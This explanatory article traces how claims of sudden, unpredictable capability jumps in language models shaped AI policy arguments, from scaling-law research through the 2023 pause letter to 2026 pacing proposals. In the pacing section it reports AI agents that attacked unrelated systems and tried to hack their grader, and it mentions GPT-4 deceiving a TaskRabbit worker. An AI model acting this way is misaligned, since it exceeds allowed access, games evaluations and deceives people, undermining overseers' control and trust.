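# How claims of unpredictable AI capability jumps have been used in policy arguments

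## What a capability jump is and how it became a reason for policy

A capability jump is a large rise in what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do over a small increase in its scale, over a short time, or from one release to the next. Writers often don't say which of these they mean. Most of the evidence concerns scale and comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Since 2022, researchers, campaigners, companies and lawmakers have argued that such models can gain abilities suddenly and without warning. For that reason, they have asked governments to pause, license or test the models before anyone has shown that the models do harm. Critics answer that many of the jumps come from how researchers score their tests.

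### Scale, loss and three-digit addition

To train a language model, developers adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts the next piece of a text well. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the number of parameters and with the amount of text. Loss is the model's average error at the prediction. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a regular curve, a power law, as model size, data or compute grows. A fitted curve of this kind is a scaling law. For compute it has the form

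L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the training compute, L∞ is a floor that more compute cannot get below, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss approaches the floor. In many experiments α is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove only about 11% of the loss above the floor. The curve is also a local fit with no theorem behind it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

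Loss means little to anyone outside a laboratory. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, measure what a model can do, and their scores can follow a quite different pattern from loss. The standard example is three-digit addition, which OpenAI's researchers tested in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3. They gave eight versions of the model 2,000 random sums of two whole numbers below 1,000, put 50 solved examples in the prompt, and marked an answer right only if it matched exactly. The table shows each version's score beside the training compute that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists for it.

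| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Three-digit sums answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80.4% |

Over the first six rows, compute grows about fiftyfold and the score stays under 1%. Extrapolating from those six points would have given a very low score for the last model. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the result, since the OpenAI team searched the training data for the 2,000 test sums and found only 17. Wrong answers often came from a failure to carry the one, which looks more like bad arithmetic than bad recall.

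People who retell this tend to leave out two details. The first is that the last step in the table is almost a fourteenfold increase in compute, with no model in between. Ruan and colleagues note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that a smooth but steep curve can look like a break when a study has only about five models spread over many orders of magnitude. The second is that the 80% score came from one way of prompting the model. With a single solved example in the prompt, the same model scored 65.5%, and with none it scored 34.2%. A score therefore depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools or further training that people use to bring out what a model can already do.

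### Two meanings of "emergence"

Researchers call abilities like this one emergent, which has caused a lot of confusion because the word already had a meaning. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it is hard to work out from the parts alone, as with the behaviour of an ant colony or a market price. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that in this sense every ability of a neural network is emergent. Programmers design the network's simple structure and its training procedure, but they don't write in rules such as the one for carrying the one.

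That older meaning doesn't require sudden change. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) give the example of fluid dynamics, which describes a liquid by its mass and pressure without tracking molecules. The fluid's properties are emergent because this shorter description works. They are stricter than CSET about neural networks. To call an ability emergent, they would want evidence that the network has formed a compact internal representation that it uses to perform the task, and a jump in a benchmark score doesn't provide that evidence. They think the word "learning" would be enough for most of what the language-model literature describes.

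The newer and narrower meaning is an ability that appears suddenly and unexpectedly as models grow. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used "emergence" more broadly in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase. He was following the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Some of Steinhardt's examples were gradual, and he used "phase transition" for the cases where the change is sharp. Later that year, Wei and colleagues adapted his definition and combined the two ideas, so that an emergent ability became one that shows a phase transition. In *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023), Rogers and Luccioni count at least four uses of the word in research on language models.

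The distinction matters for policy because every model has emergent abilities in the complex-systems sense, so saying that AI models have them doesn't help a legislator judge whether dangerous abilities will appear without warning. The two meanings are easy to confuse. The American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody had expected. CSET notes that this claim was never part of any scientific definition of emergence.

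### What Wei and colleagues counted

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper infers from this that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. In practice, it looks for scores that are no better than guessing up to some scale and well above guessing beyond it.

Their largest source was BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of 210 tasks, which two of them sorted by hand. They judged 67 tasks emergent, a little under a third, and 58 smoothly improving. On another 45, no model beat guessing, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because the results were too noisy. *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a separate list by Wei, adds 51 subjects from MMLU, an exam-style test, seven single tasks, and twelve prompting methods that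 help only large models.

The abilities are mostly harmless ones, such as unscrambling words, spotting irony, and matching Swahili proverbs to English ones. Answering exam questions on virology and computer security is about the closest the list comes to a dangerous ability. Expecting hazardous abilities to arrive in the same way means inferring it from how harmless ones arrived. Wei and colleagues make this inference cautiously, writing that risks "could also emerge".

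"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jump, which gives forecasters little basis for prediction. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, which surprised the researchers because arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples. The paper also describes a benchmark called Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times the compute, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested.

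The scale at which an ability appears is also not fixed. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had not, though both were larger and trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one likely reason. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports a score of 100% on simple addition for a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. That is less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameter count, though it does not show that the smaller model took less compute to train. Any rule that uses a model's size to judge its danger has to account for these changes.

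Wei and colleagues also raised the objection that critics later made against them, warning that exact matching "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". Under exact matching, a sum with one wrong digit scores zero, just as gibberish does. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that small models were improving even while their scores stayed near chance, because their loss on the correct answers fell. They still called the tasks emergent because they could not predict from the falling loss at what scale the scores would rise sharply, and because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where one small error cannot ruin a long answer. The definition is still in use, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it together with the objection that the choice of metric creates the jumps.

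### From surprise to a case for rules

The policy argument is slightly older than the famous definition. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) started from the claim that a model's loss is predictable before training but its specific abilities are not. They compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the temperature on a given day. Besides three-digit addition, they cited Google models that write computer programs. The models' success rate rose from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters doubled, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. All of them worked at the AI company Anthropic, which released the paper in February 2022 with a policy memo and described it as meant to be useful to policymakers.

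In this argument, predictable loss makes bigger models a fairly safe investment, so companies keep building them, but unpredictable abilities mean that the companies don't know exactly what they are building. If loss were as unpredictable as the abilities, fewer companies would fund bigger models, and the problem would be smaller.

Much of what worried Ganguli and colleagues had little to do with sharp jumps, though. They asked models of increasing size to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task nobody had built the models to do. Accuracy rose with size and reached 63% for the largest model, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk score designed for the purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The ability had grown gradually, but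 nobody noticed it until someone tested for it. Ganguli and colleagues described a similar surprise with a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any subject.

Their recommendations were modest beside what came later:

- subsidised computing, so that academics and governments can study large models;
- more red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour before release;
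- experiments with new forms of oversight, from voluntary good practice to standards and legislation;
- better evaluation tools, including ones that search for abilities nobody has listed;
- research into how often abrupt jumps happen and whether anything signals them in advance.

They could answer that last question only from their own experience, which was that jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are "not especially rare". They did not call for a pause, a licence or a legal threshold on compute.

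The element of time came from an earlier essay. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, estimated that a new ability takes between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a technology. An ability such as hacking could therefore do damage before anyone had reacted. He wanted people to think a decade ahead, starting at once. His figures are rough, and he took them from a handful of cases, but with them the argument has all its parts:

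1. **Sharpness.** An ability goes from near zero to usable over a small increase in scale.
2. **Unpredictability.** Nobody can say beforehand when an ability will appear.
3. **Late discovery.** Developers may notice an ability only after they have trained or released the model.
4. **Short warning.** The warning time, from a detectable sign of a dangerous ability to the ability itself, is shorter than the time that developers and governments need to respond.
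5. **Conclusion.** Governments should therefore put rules in force before there is evidence of danger.

A rule of this kind is a precautionary policy, meaning a burdensome measure taken before anyone has shown that the harm it guards against occurs. The argument also depends on a premise missing from the list, that some of the coming abilities will be dangerous enough to justify the burden. Findings about three-digit addition are not evidence for or against that premise.

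The policy argument depends mostly on the claim that warning will be short. Sharpness, unpredictability and late discovery are reasons to believe that claim, though it could be true without sharpness, simply because legislatures are slow. The three reasons are also independent of one another. Ice melts sharply but at a predictable temperature. The ability to predict reoffending improved gradually, yet people were still surprised when it appeared in a language model. A capability can also be discovered late without any change of scale. GPT-3 dates from 2020, but researchers did not report until 2022 that it solved many more mathematical word problems if the prompt told it to think step by step.

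These are easy to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for policymakers, illustrates sudden "emergent capabilities" with models that became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work in steps. This jump came from a change in the prompt. A critic can answer the claim of sharpness by showing that addition improves smoothly with scale, but a regulator could accept that evidence and still worry about what a released model will do under new prompting methods.

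## How open letters and pause proposals used the claim

In March 2023 the claim about sudden abilities moved from research papers into public debate. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which had 27,565 signatures by early May. FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, about a week before the letter.

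### What the 2023 letter rests on

FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers. If the companies could not manage that quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic disruption from AI.

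Only one sentence of the FLI letter mentions sudden abilities. In it, FLI explained that it did not want to stop AI development in general, only to step back from a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Earlier, the letter described "digital minds" that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Neither passage includes an example of a sudden jump in ability. The letter's first footnote lists twelve works on the risks of AI, but not the papers by Wei and colleagues or by Ganguli and colleagues.

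FLI's case depends very little on capability jumps being sudden. Without the phrase, FLI would still be criticising the race between companies and the lack of careful planning and management, and arguing that "unelected tech leaders" should not settle such questions alone. It asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. The first two could happen quite gradually.

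FLI's open letter held that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". That puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can hardly meet it if nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do. But a developer could also fail the test for more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of competent auditors, and FLI gave those more attention in the letter.

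FLI's letter gives the race between AI labs as its reason for pausing training. A sceptic could ask why labs should stop training a model when they could test it and hold back its release. One answer is that if abilities appear suddenly with scale, tests on GPT-4 reveal little about its successor, and by the time anyone tests the successor, it already exists and someone can steal it. The letter doesn't make this argument, although this is the one place where the claim of sudden jumps would have helped its case.

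FLI also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and responded, "That point is now." By early 2023, then, an AI company had already raised the idea of slowing development without stopping it, which people later called pacing.

On 31 March FLI published answers to its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). One complaint was that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. FLI replied that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy for how powerful it is", so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. But if compute shows how powerful a model will be, the next model is less unpredictable than the letter suggested. Both claims can hold if, as Ganguli and colleagues described, general performance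 follows compute while particular abilities do not. In that case a compute threshold would limit general performance, but a particular dangerous ability could still appear below it. A harmless example is PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version, which did better than guessing on tasks where the larger GPT-3 had not. To set the threshold at GPT-4's level, FLI would also have needed to know how much compute went into GPT-4, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

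The dangers that FLI named in the FAQ are not jumps with scale either. FLI said that researchers in 2022 had shown that a model for designing medicines could design new biochemical weapons, and that testers had prompted GPT-4 to trick a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha meant to keep out bots. In both cases somebody tried a new use and found that it worked, which is late discovery. The drug model was a specialised one, and a limit on training runs larger than GPT-4's would not have applied to it.

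FLI conceded that its reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped the pause would channel the political will for them. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted recombinant DNA experiments because of possible hazards, and the 1975 Asilomar conference then set rules for resuming them. That is a reasonable precedent for acting before harm is certain, which the biologists did without needing a theory of sudden change.

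### Self-taught chemistry

Popular versions of the claim were much stronger than FLI's. In the week the letter came out, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, posted that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" and warned, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." He wrote that nobody had programmed it to learn chemistry, and that it had decided to teach itself and then offered its knowledge to anyone who asked.

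Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who later co-wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence*, replied publicly that every sentence of Murphy's statement was incorrect. *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (Mitchell, 2023) argues that ChatGPT doesn't decide anything, because it contains no agent with intentions, only a statistical model of the text it learned from. It also argues that chemistry was in the model in the relevant sense, because the training data included plenty of writing about chemistry. Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand, and that his critics were ridiculing policymakers' vocabulary to scare them off regulation. Mitchell found that strange, because many of those critics, including her, wanted the same transparency from technology companies that he did.

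Murphy was partly right. Nobody wrote the rules of chemistry into ChatGPT, so its skill was emergent in the older, complex-systems sense. But his mistake about the data matters for policy. A regulator who knows what a model's training text contains has some idea of what to test for, which would not be true if abilities came from nowhere. Still, knowing that GPT-3's training data contained arithmetic would not have told anyone at what size the model would start getting three-digit sums right.

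Murphy's conclusion, "We aren't ready", is the premise of short warning, and it doesn't need a self-taught chemist to support it.

The *60 Minutes* report on self-teaching AI followed in April 2023. Its main example was a Google program that began using Bengali after a few prompts, although the reporter said it had not been trained in the language. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that the training text of Google's PaLM did include Bengali. Google's staff may still have been surprised by how few prompts were needed to elicit the ability, but that would be a much smaller surprise than a program learning a language absent from its training data.

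### Critics on both sides of the letter

The first work in FLI's first footnote is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth colleague criticised the rush towards ever-larger language models. All four rejected the letter. In the passages Mitchell quotes from their statement, they objected to language that "inflates the capabilities of automated systems and anthropomorphizes them", which they thought misleads people about where responsibility lies: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They asked for laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for their products' output.

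Those passages leave open whether abilities are hard to foresee, but imply that the answer shouldn't affect who pays for harm. A company that can claim nobody could have predicted its model's behaviour has the start of a defence, and talk of unpredictable digital minds supports it. If the company is liable either way, it bears the risk of unpredictable behaviour and so has a reason to test longer before selling the model.

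Melanie Mitchell agreed with some of the letter, including its call for more accurate and transparent systems, but did not sign it. She objected most to the statement that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", for which FLI cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft researchers. She noted that outsiders could not repeat the Microsoft experiments because they had no access to the version of GPT-4 used or to its training data. Her doubt about what AI can do is now out of date, but her demand for independent evaluation is less so, and by 2026 the head of a leading AI company was making it too.

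Others found the letter too weak. A day after it appeared, *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calling for a shutdown of all large training runs. He proposed a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a model, which governments would lower over the years as better methods let smaller runs reach the same abilities. FLI's fixed benchmark did not allow for such improvements. He also wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. He argued that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and that nobody has much insight into the "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" inside a model. This argument depends on ignorance of how models work, so it would be no stronger or weaker if every benchmark score rose in a straight line.

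### Two statements without the claim

The best-known statements of the following years make no claim about jumps in capability. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement does not describe how AI might become that dangerous, or whether it would happen suddenly.

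In October 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely, and strong public support for doing so. The preamble mentions the companies' stated aim of building superintelligence within a decade and lists the harms that people fear. This statement, too, does not claim that abilities appear without warning. Like the 2023 letter, it places the burden of proof on those who want to build the systems.

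Short texts like these probably gathered wide support because people could sign them while disagreeing about the mechanism. But they give legislators nothing to measure and no indication of when a danger would arrive.

### Amodei's turn to pacing

When the argument from sudden change returned in 2026, its advocates attributed the change to a different cause. The best known of them was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had co-written *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* four years earlier. In a June 2026 essay, he worried that the first policy measures on AI were at least a year out of step with its progress. On 12 September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models and giving two reasons.

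One was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since "roughly this summer", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He thought that, if left unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being asked to. They also tried to hack into the grader evaluating them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

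Only the first of these reasons comes from the 2022 argument. The second combines evidence of misbehaviour with a forecast of growing ability, and that forecast could come from a smooth trend.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how models are trained as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
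2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training. He also thought the pause FLI wanted in 2023 "made little sense" because it was unclear what anyone would have done with the time. Models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so he thought studying their alignment (how well their behaviour fits human intentions) would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could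 greatly reduce the risk.

This is a fair objection to a pause for technical research. It is less fair to the letter, since FLI mostly wanted the time for protocols, auditors and regulators, none of which required a more capable model. Three years later, Amodei was asking for outside evaluators and common standards. Still, his objection raises a point that the four premises omit, which is that the value of extra time depends on what people can do with it, and that changes as the models change.

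### From surprise with scale to speed of research

The argument of 2022 and 2023 was that abilities surprise people because models get bigger, while Amodei's is that abilities arrive too fast because models do the research. Amodei has also expressed surprise. According to *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean report of his onstage interview in San Francisco in September, he said he was surprised that such a pace was possible. His surprise was at the rate of progress, whereas Wei and colleagues were surprised by particular skills at a particular model size.

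Proof that abilities improve smoothly with scale would damage the older argument but not the new one, because smooth improvement can still be fast enough to leave little time to react. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (CBS News) reports that Amodei called the growth "exponential" and, for that reason, a sign that developers needed to slow down. Exponential growth is smooth, and anyone who knows its rate can project it forward.

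Amodei's two descriptions don't quite match, though. A steady exponential grows by the same percentage in 2026 as in any other year. "Drastically faster" since the summer means that the growth rate itself went up, and his claim that something new has begun depends on that increase. A steady exponential calls for rules that keep up with a known rate, while a rise in the growth rate suggests that there may be another, and that forecasters using the old trend will be late.

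Some outside evidence supports it. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The question of how reliable such measurements are applies to trends in general.

The appropriate policy also depends on the cause of the danger. If the cause is size, governments should limit the size of training runs, and FLI's use of compute as a proxy follows naturally. If the cause is a model's work on its successor, limiting that work is the more direct remedy, and the compute used in one training run is a rather poor guide to that work.

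### The five principles and the waiting period

Amodei proposed such a limit on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a new frontier model each time they begin to train it or begin to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
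2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The first step of the September plan becomes compulsory.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A new and significantly more capable model may not help to improve future models until a waiting period is over.
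5. **Pacing the frontier.** In the words that Ortutay (2026) quotes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the law would block models that reach "certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

The first two address late discovery better than a test at the point of sale does, because they apply before release. A company's own staff and computers are the first to be exposed to a dangerous model.

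Only the fourth principle is new. Amodei described self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data or speeds up calculations on their chips. At the other end, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor would do the same. He thought this second extreme was dangerous and possibly near. The waiting period separates the two without anyone having to decide which tasks count as dangerous self-improvement. He suggested starting with 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

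Anthropic adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research into making later ones more capable, though safety and security work may continue (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Reuters, in The Straits Times, cited the gap between the 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei replied that Anthropic may extend the period, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

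Suppose a company under such a rule takes 180 days to produce each new generation of model and must then wait before using it for research. If all progress stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the interval between generations by 8%, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by 50%. If automated research cut the 180 days to 30, the same waits would lengthen the interval by 47% and 300%. The real effect is smaller, because the company keeps working with its older models in the meantime. This pattern is sensible for a precaution, because the rule causes little delay while progress is slow and has the most effect in the runaway case it is meant to prevent.

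Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. It moved staff to safety and security work and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. The delay is therefore strictly precautionary, but it is also voluntary, and the company can end it at any time.

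He still opposed anything stronger, and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He wrote that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He also rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the odds.

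### The case for stopping

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a full pause, and Eli Lifland set out its case in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The group wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without falling behind.

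Lifland and Amodei disagree more about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe than about whether progress can be sudden. Amodei thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so a purely domestic slowdown would use up that lead before the work was done. If Lifland is right about how long the work will take, his conclusion about China more or less follows, and Amodei's speed limit is too small, whatever its merits.

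The AI Futures Project has estimated how small the delays would be. In its model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, in force from January 2027, delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout the acceleration, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would set progress back by two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on the group's own assumptions about how automated research speeds up further research. The group also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, which Lifland admits is generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater"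 abilities, so a company that improves its models in many small steps might never trigger it.

Those months look short next to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Most of the time would have to come from his fifth principle, which Lifland has doubts about. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than tie permission to capability thresholds and matching safety measures. Inspectors can measure compute without first finding out what a model can do. Lifland also expects government decisions to block models to be disputed, because risk assessment is poor, though he still wants governments to have that power.

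Other critics criticized the motives and the enforcement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, supported much of the proposed law in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), including its refusal to override stricter state laws. But he complained that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make the risks very small.

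Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, had replied to the first essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and observed that Amodei's company was winning the race. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei had not been concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. The second essay partly addresses this objection by proposing compulsory testing and a government power to block models, but until a legislature acts, Anthropic is holding itself to its own promises.

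### The case against slowing down

Several of Amodei's rivals, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google and Elon Musk, responded sympathetically to the September essay. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train most of the large models, did not. "We don't need any new laws," he told a conference that Amodei had addressed shortly before, and he advised the industry to "run as fast as you can" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

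Huang argues, in Jeong's longer account, that safety comes first but is an engineering problem, so nobody has to trade it against speed. In his view, a company with good enough test environments can manage the risks, and it need not release a product it can't confirm is safe. He adds that the market already punishes companies that get this wrong. He also told CBS News that the United States should move as fast as it can without releasing unsafe products, according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

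President Donald Trump took a harder line two days after the first essay. He telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage at another event and called the fears about AI a "hoax", as Compton (2026) describes in *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit*. Trump suspected that the people trying to slow AI down had political motives or were serving a Chinese scheme. Huang was more measured on that occasion. He acknowledged the courage of a whistleblower from Anthropic but thought the panic was forcing a false choice on people, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

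Nvidia profits from every large training run, so Huang's argument should be checked, though not dismissed for that reason. It can hold even if capabilities jump sharply and unpredictably, provided that tests find each new ability before customers get the model and that the model does no harm before release. The second condition is less secure. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the agents were trying to break into the grader evaluating them, so some of the trouble occurred during testing itself. A model used inside the company for its first months to improve its successor can also speed up the whole field without ever becoming a product that Huang's market could reject.

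## How the claim entered regulatory proposals and law

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July 2023, less than four months after FLI's letter, used the claim about sudden abilities to argue in detail for legislation. The white paper lists 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and notes that not all of them endorse every claim in it. It proposed standing rules rather than the six-month pause FLI had requested. These rules would set safety standards, require developers to report to regulators, and be enforced, possibly through licences to release or even develop the most capable models.

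### The Unexpected Capabilities Problem

Anderljung and colleagues use "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They chose the word "could" deliberately. They did not think that any general-purpose model of 2023 had such abilities, and they wanted the rules to apply before anyone knew that a model did. That makes their proposal a precautionary policy, and a large part of its justification is what they call the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. The argument goes like this:

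1. A model's overall performance, measured by its loss, improves smoothly with more compute, parameters and data.
2. Particular abilities can still improve quite suddenly, so the smooth curve doesn't reveal when one of them will appear.
3. A general-purpose model might be good at so many tasks that nobody can test them all. Developers may therefore miss an ability that the model already has.
4. A model can go on gaining abilities after release, because users find better prompts, customers train it further on their own data, and programmers connect it to tools.
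5. Rules that apply only where somebody uses a model in a risky setting, such as policing or a power grid, therefore come too late. They have to cover development, release and the period after release.

Step 2 repeats what Ganguli and colleagues had argued the year before. As evidence, Anderljung and colleagues reprint a chart from Wei and colleagues' paper under the caption "Certain capabilities seem to emerge suddenly", and they cite a sceptical study and a reply to it in a footnote. Their examples in the text are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, none of which is dangerous.

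The evidence for steps 3 and 4 is different in kind and better. It includes five known techniques for improving a finished model's performance, among them step-by-step prompting and access to a calculator or search engine. Years after GPT-3's release, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. The paper also quotes Amodei, who told a newspaper that a company must "deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of what a model can do.

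The conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4 even if step 2 is wrong, so a reader can reject the chart and still accept the policy. Even if every ability improved smoothly, a regulator who looked only at how hospitals and power companies use a model would miss an ability that a stranger brings out with a new prompt. Step 2 adds urgency because it means that a developer can't rely on the previous model's test results.

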